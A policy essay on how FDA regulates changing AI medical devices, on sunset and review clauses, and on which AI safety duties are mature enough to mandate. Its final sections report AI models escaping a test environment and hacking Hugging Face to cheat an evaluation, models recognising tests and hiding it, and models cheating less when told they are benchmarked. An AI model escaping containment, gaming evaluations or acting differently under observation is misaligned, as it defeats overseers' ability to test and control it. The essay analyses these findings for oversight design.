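The statute sets the broadest tests. For the riskiest devices, FDA must find a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most AI devices are of moderate risk and go through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Neither test specifies a measurement, so Congress did not have to rewrite the tests when devices began to include AI.

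FDA's regulations are also binding, and cover matters such as how a manufacturer controls quality and which changes need a new application. Voluntary standards that FDA formally recognises sit below the regulations. *AI in imaging* gives the example of AAMI CR34971:2022, which applies the general risk management standard for medical devices to machine learning.

FDA's guidance is the lowest layer. It describes the agency's "current thinking" and binds neither FDA nor anyone else, so a manufacturer can use a different method that satisfies the law. Guidance contains most of the advice on AI, including how to separate training data from test data and how to tell users about an update.

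### Approving a change before anyone makes it

The FDA evaluates a device at one point and expects it to stay much the same afterwards. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. This approach suits a hip implant better than an AI model, which its maker might want to retrain several times a year.

In April 2019 FDA proposed a solution, the predetermined change control plan, or PCCP. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the device statute. For high-risk devices, the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* removes the need for a supplemental application for changes "consistent with" a plan FDA has approved. The same applies to devices cleared through 510(k). Congress left nearly all the technical content to FDA and the manufacturer.

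The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a December 2024 version after only eight months. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
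- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and its decision has to cover every planned change. The maker can then carry out those changes without asking FDA again, as long as it follows the protocol and keeps records.

The guidance is voluntary, but a maker must follow its plan once FDA has authorised it. If the maker departs from the plan, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and FDA can ask a court to have it seized. The binding technical detail is therefore in a document written for one product. If a test in the plan turns out to be poor, the maker can ask FDA to authorise a better one without changing any other company's obligations.

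Section 515C also guards against small changes that FDA has not reviewed adding up from one product to the next. A competitor that wants to show its new product is equivalent to a device with a plan must compare the product with the version of that device FDA originally reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

### An X-ray model retrained on new data

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes so that a radiologist can look at the most urgent images first. The maker plans to retrain the model to detect more misplaced tubes and work with more brands of X-ray machine. FDA uses letters instead of numbers for the targets, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the original model detects 85 per cent of misplaced tubes and the plan's target is 90 per cent.

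1. The maker collects new X-rays in the way the protocol describes. It keeps a separate test set, generally from different hospitals, that the model never sees in training.
2. It retrains the model on the rest.
3. It runs the new model on the test set. Of 200 misplaced tubes, the model catches 184, or 92 per cent.
4. It compares the result with the pass mark. With only 200 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 87 to 95 per cent.
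5. It checks that the model performs equally well on images from the new machines.
6. It updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases the new version.

The result depends on how the plan words the pass mark in step 4. If the whole interval must lie above the old 85 per cent, the model passes. If it must lie above 90, the model fails and the maker needs more test cases or a better model. Because FDA and the maker agreed on the wording before either saw the data, the maker can't choose the more convenient version afterwards.

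In FDA's example, the maker also uses the same images to train the model to detect a collapsed lung, and the model does this just as accurately. That change needs a new submission because the plan didn't mention it. A planned change also needs a new submission if the maker doesn't follow the protocol for it. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model as planned, but has to evaluate the results against a different reference from the one in its protocol.

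An update to Fibresolve shows how much a plan can cover. The software reads CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes its second version, which added another type of neural network and took account of the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Under the plan, the new version could not be more than ten percentage points worse than the original at detecting the disease or at ruling it out. Among 83 patients with the disease, the new version detected it in 37 and the original in 34. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but it met the plan's condition.

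This was a substantial redesign for a maker to make without a new submission. A ten-point margin is also fairly generous for a device that originally detected only 41 per cent of cases, though the update also had to meet the original accuracy targets. The evidence comes from the maker's own study, which tested both versions on the same 300 patients used to validate the first. Reusing these patients makes the comparison between versions precise, but provides little evidence of how either would perform on new patients.

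### How many devices have a plan?

Few manufacturers have used the new power. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. The team thought unidentified barriers were discouraging manufacturers, because companies with different levels of experience had got plans authorised.

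Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7 per cent) in 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. These figures are hard to reconcile, and part of the reason may be that FDA's records are inconsistent. The public database and the device's own summary did not match for nine of the 34 radiology devices. In every count, most devices have no plan, though the radiology figures suggest that use is growing.

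The public also learns little about the plans that exist. Dabek's team found all four elements it looked for in 72 per cent of the public descriptions. The radiology review found no public summary that described continuous monitoring of the device or gave the drop in performance that would trigger retraining. Manufacturers may have given FDA this information in confidence, but a hospital can't tell from the summary whether anyone will notice if the software gets worse, and researchers can't compare plans to find out which protocols work.

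### What Congress fixed in 2016

Section 515C contains hardly any technical detail. Congress included more in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device and so from FDA's authority. They include administrative programs, electronic patient records and wellness apps. The act also excluded clinical decision support, software that helps doctors and other professionals decide on a patient's care, if it meets four criteria. It must:

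- not acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out
- display, analyse or print medical information
- support professionals or give them recommendations
- let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't mainly rely on the software

The last criterion suits a program that applies a published treatment guideline, because a doctor can look the guideline up. It is much harder to apply to a neural network, because even the developers often can't trace how the network reached a particular answer.

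FDA can't change these criteria, but it has changed how it reads them. Under its strict guidance of September 2022, software counted as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics accused FDA of adding conditions that the statute arguably did not contain. One of them was Senator Bill Cassidy, who now chairs the Senate's health committee.

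On 6 January 2026, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) replaced that guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compare the two versions in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. FDA now intends not to regulate software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It takes the same approach to some risk scores. For example, a program may predict a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test without FDA's review, but it needs that review if it predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours. The guidance doesn't make clear where the line falls between those two cases.

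FDA said that it would not enforce the law against these products, a policy called enforcement discretion, which it can withdraw later. It did not say that they fall outside the definition of a device. The statute's fixed text limits FDA most when it wants to tighten its oversight. FDA can choose not to regulate software that the statute covers, but to regulate software that Congress excluded, it has to issue a formal order finding that the software is likely to cause serious harm. A strict reading of the criteria is also riskier for FDA now that *Loper Bright* has ended judges' deference to agencies.

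### A new quality rule with an old standard

FDA's rule on quality management, in force since 2 February 2026, requires manufacturers to follow ISO 13485:2016, an international standard. The rule cites the 2016 edition specifically, so a new edition will not change the requirements until FDA amends the rule. The 2016 edition was almost ten years old when the rule took effect.

This lock-in is milder than that of the workplace exposure limits. The standard describes how a company should organise its work, which changes more slowly than test methods. FDA also judged its requirements substantially similar to those of the old rule, and many manufacturers had to follow the standard anyway to sell in other countries. If other countries adopted a new edition and FDA did not, companies would have to satisfy both editions, which could undo the benefit of a shared standard.

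Generative AI may cause problems sooner. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the quality rule requires manufacturers to recheck a released product when they change its design. But a product built on generative AI may change continuously, or its performance may drift without a distinct design change. In September 2026, seven months after the rule took effect, Lenz suggested that it may need updating.

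### The cost of being able to change course quickly

A company can ignore FDA's guidance, but it then has to persuade FDA to accept another approach, and most companies have little reason to try. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* tells clients that guidance creates no enforceable duties, but still advises those who relied on the old versions to review the new ones closely.

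Guidance can also affect companies unequally. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, large technology companies had long sold fitness watches with heart rate monitors that FDA did not regulate. When smaller and more cautious companies asked FDA about similar products, it sometimes told them that theirs were medical devices.

FDA published the January 2026 guidance on decision support without a draft or public comments, along with new guidance on wellness products. The next day it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). FDA had warned WHOOP, which makes a wearable that estimates blood pressure, that such an estimate was "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. The new wellness guidance reversed that position, and a product of this kind can now be exempt if the maker presents it only as a wellness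 tool and meets several other conditions.

The new position may well be better, and Gonzalez and Newberger thought the warning to WHOOP had a weak legal basis. But they also questioned whether FDA had put innovation ahead of patient safety. Patients had no formal opportunity to object before the change. A future commissioner could reverse it just as abruptly, and companies that had launched products under the new position would then need authorisation for them.

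Public consultation didn't prevent complaints about the 2022 guidance either. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* says that one complaint was how much the final version differed from the draft. Consultation also takes time. FDA first proposed change plans in April 2019, published draft guidance four years later and finished it in December 2024. That is no faster than many regulations, although FDA had to wait for Congress to authorise the plans.

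### What recalls reveal about safety

A flexible system is worth having only if the devices it authorises are safe. A study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 found that 60, or about 6 per cent, had been recalled, with 182 recall events in total. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

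These early recalls suggest that better testing before sale might have found faults in some devices. The 510(k) route doesn't generally require a prospective clinical study, in which researchers follow new patients. Recalls are an imperfect measure because a careful company may recall a product for a minor fault, while a careless one may overlook a serious fault. The figures also can't show whether change plans are safe, since very few of the devices had one.

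A gradual loss of accuracy is harder to detect than a sudden fault. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it, because it isn't an event that anyone has to report. A model might miss slightly more tumours each year as hospitals replace their scanners, without any single case looking like a malfunction.

Congress has asked FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after sale. Some stakeholders think its existing powers are enough. FDA has kept its review before sale for one large group, computer-aided detection devices. It recently refused a petition to exempt them from this 510(k) review, and treated change plans as the better way to handle updates.

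### The European version

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this documentation must be, and that EU device law has no direct equivalent. The main expert guidance on significant changes, MDCG 2020-3, covers only older devices still on sale under transitional rules. For other devices, how a change is handled depends on the manufacturer's quality system and its notified body, which is an outside assessor. A manufacturer could therefore have its planned changes accepted under the AI Act and still need its notified body to approve them under device law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising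 the device rules, which requires the agreement of Parliament and the Council.

### Could general-purpose AI have a change plan?

A plan of this kind depends on a medical device having a stated use and measurable results, and on its maker usually needing FDA's permission to sell it. The feeding tube software performs one task, a radiologist can confirm where each tube ended up, and FDA can refuse to authorise the product if the plan is poor.

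General-purpose models have no single stated use, which makes it hard to list future changes and removes a limit that FDA relies on. In another of FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that detects when an intensive care patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new model can also predict instability in advance. The maker needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability. A limit on advertising would not help if a general-purpose model unexpectedly gained a dangerous ability, such as helping people to make weapons, because users could find it themselves.

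Measuring a model's dangerous capabilities is also harder than measuring a diagnostic device's accuracy. Pathologists had examined lung tissue from 95 per cent of the patients in the Fibresolve study, so the researchers could be fairly sure who had the disease. There is no equivalent way to test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack that nobody has yet attempted.

Developers of general-purpose models also don't need a regulator's approval before release, even in the EU. The safety frameworks that California requires resemble change plans, but the developer chooses its own pass marks and no regulator approves them.

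FDA is finding generative AI difficult to regulate. By June 2026 it did not appear to have authorised any device that used the technology. In August it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes testing such devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors. A device would first undergo standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. Its maker would then confirm the results in clinical conditions, for example by running the device alongside doctors without letting it affect treatment. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The paper is not guidance, and it leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers.

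Lenz finds that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should set acceptance criteria for a device whose answers vary. Without these criteria, a change plan has no standard for judging whether a change is acceptable. Many of these devices would run on a general-purpose model from another company, which might update it without consulting the device maker. The paper raises the possibility that model developers could file information with FDA for device makers to refer to. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe.

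Some parts of the method could still work outside medicine. A regulator could require a developer to commit, before training an update, to the tests it will run and the results that would stop the release. It could also require a comparison with the original model as well as the latest one, so that safeguards can't weaken a little with every version. For example, a developer could test each version on a fixed set of dangerous requests and promise that no update would comply with more of them than the original did. This would catch an update that weakened the safeguards, though it would not show whether the original was safe. If attackers found new ways to phrase their requests, the regulator could approve a new test set for that developer without changing any law.

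## Do sunset and review clauses prevent lock-in?

A regulator with the power to update a rule may never use it. The European Commission, for example, can update the AI Act's computing threshold but has not yet done so. Lawmakers can try to prevent this by writing into the law a date or trigger for the rule to expire or be reviewed. Such clauses do make legislators and officials revisit the subject, but those officials and legislators rarely have better evidence by then unless somebody has funded research in the meantime.

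### What happens if nobody acts

The clauses differ mainly in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Device | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lapsed in June 2026 |
| Review clause | The rule stays | Article 112 of the EU's AI Act |
| Conditional start | The rule waits for an event, or for a backstop date if there is one | The Commission's November 2025 proposal on high-risk AI |
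| Automatic formula | The number changes by itself | US income tax brackets, which rise with inflation |

Legislators used sunset clauses heavily during the COVID-19 pandemic, mainly to ensure that restrictions lasted no longer than necessary, according to Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022). Clauses that let a law take effect only once a condition is met are less well known. Ranchordás (2015), in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, calls them "sunrise clauses" and describes a simple related device, the tie-bar, which Michigan legislators use to make one bill take effect only if another also passes.

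The Commission's five-year powers to adopt delegated acts renew automatically, so inaction keeps them in force even though the time limit looks like a sunset clause.

### The case for making a law expire

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) argues that an expiry date helps most when lawmakers' first decision is likely to be wrong. Lawmakers can act on what they know, then vote again when they know more. After a frightening event, public alarm may also fade before the second vote. Lobbyists have more reason to be honest, because legislators can punish them at renewal for misleading claims. But if the first decision was probably right, a second vote adds work and gives opponents an easy chance to end a good law.

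Immature technical requirements seem to fit this argument well. The drawback is uncertainty, since a company may not know whether to build for a rule that could disappear. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), Ranchordás replies that some temporary uncertainty may be worthwhile, because laws that keep up with society provide more certainty in the long run.

Uncertainty about renewal can also distort what lawmakers learn from a temporary law. Suppose a legislature requires AI developers to test their models for two years, then decides whether to extend the requirement. A developer that expects it to lapse might hire contractors instead of building a permanent team, and the legislature would then be judging weaker testing than a permanent rule would produce. Gersen expects lawmakers to learn more under temporary laws when the new knowledge comes from outside research than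 when it comes from watching how firms respond. That is a reason to use temporary laws for AI testing, where researchers are improving the methods anyway.

Repeated lobbying is a less certain cost. Suppose a law is worth 1 unit a year to a company, which values each year's gain at 90 per cent of the previous year's. If nobody repeals the law, it is worth:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 units

A law that lasts five years and is not renewed is worth less than half as much:

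1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 4.1 units

The company should therefore spend less to get the five-year law, though it may have to lobby again later. Gersen adds that smaller groups can afford to compete for cheaper laws, and he concludes that total lobbying could go up or down.

Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, which is the main benefit claimed for them. Gersen's own examples are mixed. Congress extended a tax credit meant to encourage hiring, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress let a tax break for employers' legal services plans expire in 1992. American states adopted many sunset clauses in the 1970s and 1980s to get rid of obsolete rules and agencies, but Ranchordás reports that legislators repeatedly renewed most of them.

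She therefore wants temporary rules to work like experiments, with a comparison group and evaluation criteria known in advance. A US appeals court made a similar point in 1975. The Federal Power Commission had repeatedly extended a trial programme of advance payments for natural gas, and the court sent the case back because the agency had never properly evaluated the results.

### How often do promised reviews take place?

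A review clause avoids the risk of losing a useful rule, but officials can ignore it more easily. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for US federal programmes that committed in advance to re-examining a rule and also gathered new evidence for the purpose. They call this combination planned adaptation. They found 32 initiatives to consider, most of them in health, safety and the environment, and only five qualified:

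- air quality standards
- aviation safety
- drug safety after approval
- human nutrition guidelines
- animal nutrition guidelines

That is 16 per cent of a list built by asking lawyers and officials for promising cases, so the share among all federal rules is probably far lower. Six of the rejected initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Other agencies studied their rules but did not change them. NHTSA, which wrote the airbag rule, had published a series of studies on how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of none that had led to a revision.

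The air quality programme shows that a good review process can lead to changes in standards. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards for six common pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research, an outside committee checks the summary, and officials then decide whether to change the standard. The agency often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and won court orders. Still, it completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others.

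For airborne particles, the agency changed the measure as well as the number. It first counted all suspended particles, including visible black smoke. When studies linked illness more closely to smaller particles, it switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress had helped by paying for a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews. The effort was proportionate, because by the estimates that McCray and colleagues cite, particle rules accounted for roughly two-thirds of the measured benefits of all US regulation:

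0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68

Lawmakers could copy some features of the successful programmes. Congress or another outside body usually imposed these programmes, since agencies worried that frequent changes would make their rules harder to enforce and make the agencies look indecisive. The people who assess the evidence also work separately from those who decide on the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates air accidents but doesn't license aircraft. It had issued more than 10,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities responsible had carried out over 80 per cent of them. Reviews also depend on funding. Scientists used to update the human nutrition guidelines about every five years, but after their core funding ended in 1995 they had to find sponsors for each review.

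A scheduled review can also encourage the research that will inform it, because funders have a reason to pay for a study if its findings could change a rule in three years. Few will pay to study a question that officials regard as closed.

### Two laws that lapsed in 2026

Section 702, which lets US intelligence agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, comes up for renewal every few years. In April 2026, lawmakers from both parties held out for a rule requiring the FBI to get a warrant before looking at Americans' information. After an overnight standoff, Congress extended the law by only ten days, according to Guariglia (2026) in *Keep Pushing*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supports the warrant rule. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that later attempts at a temporary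 extension failed with opposition from both parties. The law lapsed on 12 June.

Collection continued after the law lapsed because a court had renewed its approval of the programme in March. Each approval lasts a year, and the agencies may keep collecting until it runs out (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). By 18 November, Congress had still not settled whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

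The two sides in this dispute disagreed about how to weigh privacy against security, and neither was waiting for more evidence. The government did cite some, saying that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on the programme. The deadline gave supporters of a warrant the power to insist on one.

A temporary exemption from EU privacy law let messaging companies voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament rejected an extension in March 2026, and the exemption lapsed in April. Stan (2026), in *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*, reported that Parliament revived it on 9 July through a rarely used procedure, with an exception for encrypted messages that satisfied neither side. The exemption now runs until 8 April 2028 while legislators negotiate a permanent law, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy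 derogation to allow online checks*.

Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal* reports that Parliament had wanted judges to supervise the scanning but in the meantime came to accept that this would be hard to arrange. However, pressure to close the gap seems to have mattered more than new evidence about whether scanning works.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* may explain the different outcomes. It argues that whether a temporary law is renewed depends less on the law itself than on the permanent law that applies without it. In the EU, a lapse left companies without legal permission to scan, and enough legislators eventually preferred an imperfect renewal to none. In the United States, a lapse changed little at first, so opponents could hold out without being blamed for a loss of intelligence.

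If an AI safety duty expired under a sunset clause, there would usually be no earlier rule to fall back on. Companies that disliked the duty could end it without a majority for repeal if they had enough allies to block its renewal, which in the United States can mean one chamber of Congress.

### The AI Act's review duties

Article 112 of the AI Act contains review clauses but no sunset clause. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must consider whether the high-risk list needs new areas. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must evaluate the whole Act. It has to propose amendments only if it decides they are necessary.

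The review dates are fixed, but there may not be enough evidence by then. The Commission proposed no changes to the high-risk list in its first annual review, mainly because the high-risk rules did not apply yet. Under the original timetable, the 2029 evaluation would have followed three years of experience with listed uses such as hiring software. After the postponement, it will follow only 20 months of experience with those uses and 12 months with AI in regulated products.

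The Commission also assesses the evidence and decides whether to propose a change or adopt one itself, two jobs that the successful American programmes keep apart. The Act already provides for a panel of independent scientists to advise on general-purpose models. Legislators could have this panel publish its own assessment of the computing threshold before each review and require the Commission to answer it in writing. The Commission would still make the decision, but officials would find it harder to stop considering the threshold.

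### A start date that waited for standards

In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to its own decision that companies had adequate support, such as standards and guidelines. The duties for listed uses would have begun six months after that decision, and those for AI in regulated products twelve months after. If the decision came late or never, the duties would have begun anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

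If the Commission had decided on 1 March 2027 that makers of hiring software had enough support, their duties would have begun on 1 September, three months before the backstop. A decision after early June would have had no effect, because the backstop would have come first. The Commission had cited only one of the AI standards by late October 2026, so an early start was already unlikely.

Parliament and the Council kept the two backstop dates and dropped the condition to give companies and authorities legal certainty. That was probably the better choice. Ranchordás sees no problem with a conditional start when the condition is an objective event, but finds it harder to justify when an official has to judge whether the condition has been met. Whether support was "adequate" was a matter of judgement, and a large company might find the available documents adequate when a small one did not. Keeping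 the condition would also have meant that companies could get as little as six months' notice.

If the Commission had proposed an objective condition, such as the citation of standards on all ten subjects it had requested, the standards committees could have decided when the law began, and the companies the law regulates send experts to those committees. A backstop date limits how much anyone can gain by delaying the standards.

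Fixed dates carry the risk that standards won't be ready in time, which has already happened once in the EU. If important standards are still missing in autumn 2027, legislators will have to choose between starting the duties without them and rushing through another postponement. The Commission's version would have led to the same choice because it had the same backstop dates. It differed mainly in allowing the duties to start earlier.

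### When a number can update itself

All these clauses still need somebody to make a decision, so a formula that adjusts the rule automatically is attractive when a legislature is deadlocked. Tax brackets suit such a formula because statisticians measure inflation every year and hardly anyone disputes the purpose of the adjustment.

A computing threshold would be harder to adjust this way. Kumar and Manning's forecast used two estimates of how fast the world's AI computation grows, 3.4 times a year and 6.3 times a year. If legislators had written one of these rates into the AI Act, the 10^25 threshold would have reached one of these levels after five years:

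10^25 × 3.4^5 ≈ 4.5 × 10^27

10^25 × 6.3^5 ≈ 9.9 × 10^28

The results differ by a factor of about 22, so a modest error in the rate would soon matter a great deal. Tying the threshold to a figure measured each year would avoid this problem, but it would still exempt models as capable as those the law previously covered.

A formula also preserves any mistake the drafters made at the start. The cryptographers who studied key lengths in 1996 estimated that attackers gain one bit every 18 months. A formula based on that estimate would have raised the 40-bit export limit by 20 bits in 30 years, to 60 bits in 2026. The limit would have kept up with technology, but the keys would still be as easy to break as they were in 1996.

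### Which device for which defect?

A formula therefore suits a number that becomes outdated while the measure behind it is still sound. The revenue threshold in California's AI law is a good candidate, because it will become outdated mainly through inflation. If experts can't agree on a growth rate, it is safer to require an official to update the number.

If a rule measures the wrong thing, a formula that updates it only makes the rule look current, and a sunset clause removes the rule without supplying a better measure. Replacing the measure takes a review with research funding, outside scientists, and someone who can sue if officials miss the deadline. This process is slow, but American regulators used it to move from measuring smoke to measuring the particles that make people ill.

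A sunset clause works best for a rule that may turn out to be unnecessary and would do little harm by lapsing, such as the American export exception for key recovery. A five-year sunset would have removed that exception without harming anyone, but it stayed in the regulations until 2008. Under the same clause, most of the 1971 workplace exposure limits would have expired with nothing to replace them, because OSHA worked so slowly. That could have been disastrous, since even an outdated limit protects workers better than none.

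## Which AI safety requirements are mature enough to make binding?

Few AI safety requirements rest on a measurement as reliable as the accuracy of a diagnostic device, but some come closer than others. Six requirements are in current law or close to it: reporting incidents, securing model weights, testing for dangerous capabilities, letting outsiders attack a model, marking AI-generated content and writing a safety case.

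A duty to report incidents meets the three criteria for maturity (tracking, agreement and durability) fairly well, but a pass mark on a capability test meets them poorly. For most of the six requirements, legislators can already mandate the activity, provided they don't specify how to measure it.

### Reporting incidents and guarding the weights

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the July 2025 code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers can meet these requirements without forecasting risk, because they are reporting something that has already happened.

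Deciding what counts as an incident is harder. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on their own evaluation, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. California's law covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but a break-in that injured nobody could fall outside both definitions.

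Much of what the public knows about such behaviour therefore comes from voluntary disclosure, such as the further cases from testing that OpenAI published in September (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). Legislators could widen the definition without new science. They should not set targets for the number of incidents, because a developer that watches its models closely will have more to report. California's reporting duty has applied only since January 2026, so it is too early to know whether the reports prevent later accidents.

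Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most powerful models, and California requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they protect unreleased weights. Theft is closely connected to the harm, and security engineers broadly agree on the basic precautions, such as limiting who can copy the weights, logging access and restricting how fast data can leave the servers. Suppose the weights take up a terabyte and the developer caps outgoing data at one megabyte per second:

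1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

That gives the security team time to notice. But the cap must leave room for the model's answers to customers, and the right figure depends on the model's size and the number of users, so it doesn't belong in a statute.

Experts disagree mainly about which attackers a company should have to resist. Keeping out a criminal gang is much cheaper than keeping out a foreign intelligence service, and the Hugging Face break-in suggests that AI agents are becoming another kind of attacker. The public also has little evidence of how well the leading companies' defences work, because publishing the details would help thieves. A binding duty could name the class of attacker and let an inspector check the defences in confidence.

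### From a test score to a claim about danger

Suppose a developer reports that its model is too weak to help a novice make a biological weapon. The claim rests on a chain of steps:

1. The model scored 40 per cent on a set of laboratory questions.
2. A skilled user couldn't get a much higher score out of it.
3. The questions are a good guide to whether the model could help with the real work.
4. The model will behave in use as it did in the test.

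Only the first step is a measurement. If experts were 80 per cent confident in each of the other three, assuming the earlier ones held, they would be only about 51 per cent confident in the whole chain:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

The second step is weak because scores depend on elicitation and even on the number of tries. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent.

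If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would get all 16 answers right in only 61 per cent of cases. The real figure is higher because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions.

The exam doesn't test anything dangerous, but a safety test has to deal with the same arithmetic. An attacker who can recognise a good answer needs only one. If a model completes a harmful task in 5 per cent of independent tries, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is:

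1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

A safeguard has to work every time someone attacks it, so its score on a single try is a poor guide to how well it protects. A law that set a pass mark would have to specify the number of tries, and the right number depends on how patient and well funded the attacker is.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Kelly and colleagues chose their questions between May and July 2026, keeping only those that at least one leading model had got wrong at least once. By November the best models answered nearly all of them on a single try. Saturation is a particular problem for safety because, although a low score on an easy test gives some reassurance, a score of 98 per cent doesn't indicate how much more the model could do. The developer then needs a harder and usually more expensive test.

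Even elementary questions are difficult to write well. After checking that people could solve their questions, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the remaining 251 groups for faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer. A legislature that put a question set in an annex would write any such mistakes into law.

### When the model recognises the test

The fourth step, from behaviour in a test to behaviour in use, has become less reliable as models have learned to recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites figures from the system card (the developer's published report on a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent, so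 reading what a model writes is a poor way to tell whether it has recognised a test.

A model's ability to recognize a test matters if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study published by OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the usual fear that models behave well only when somebody is watching. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results a lot, and in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

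A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 suggests the opposite. In a forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a chance to cheat and added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

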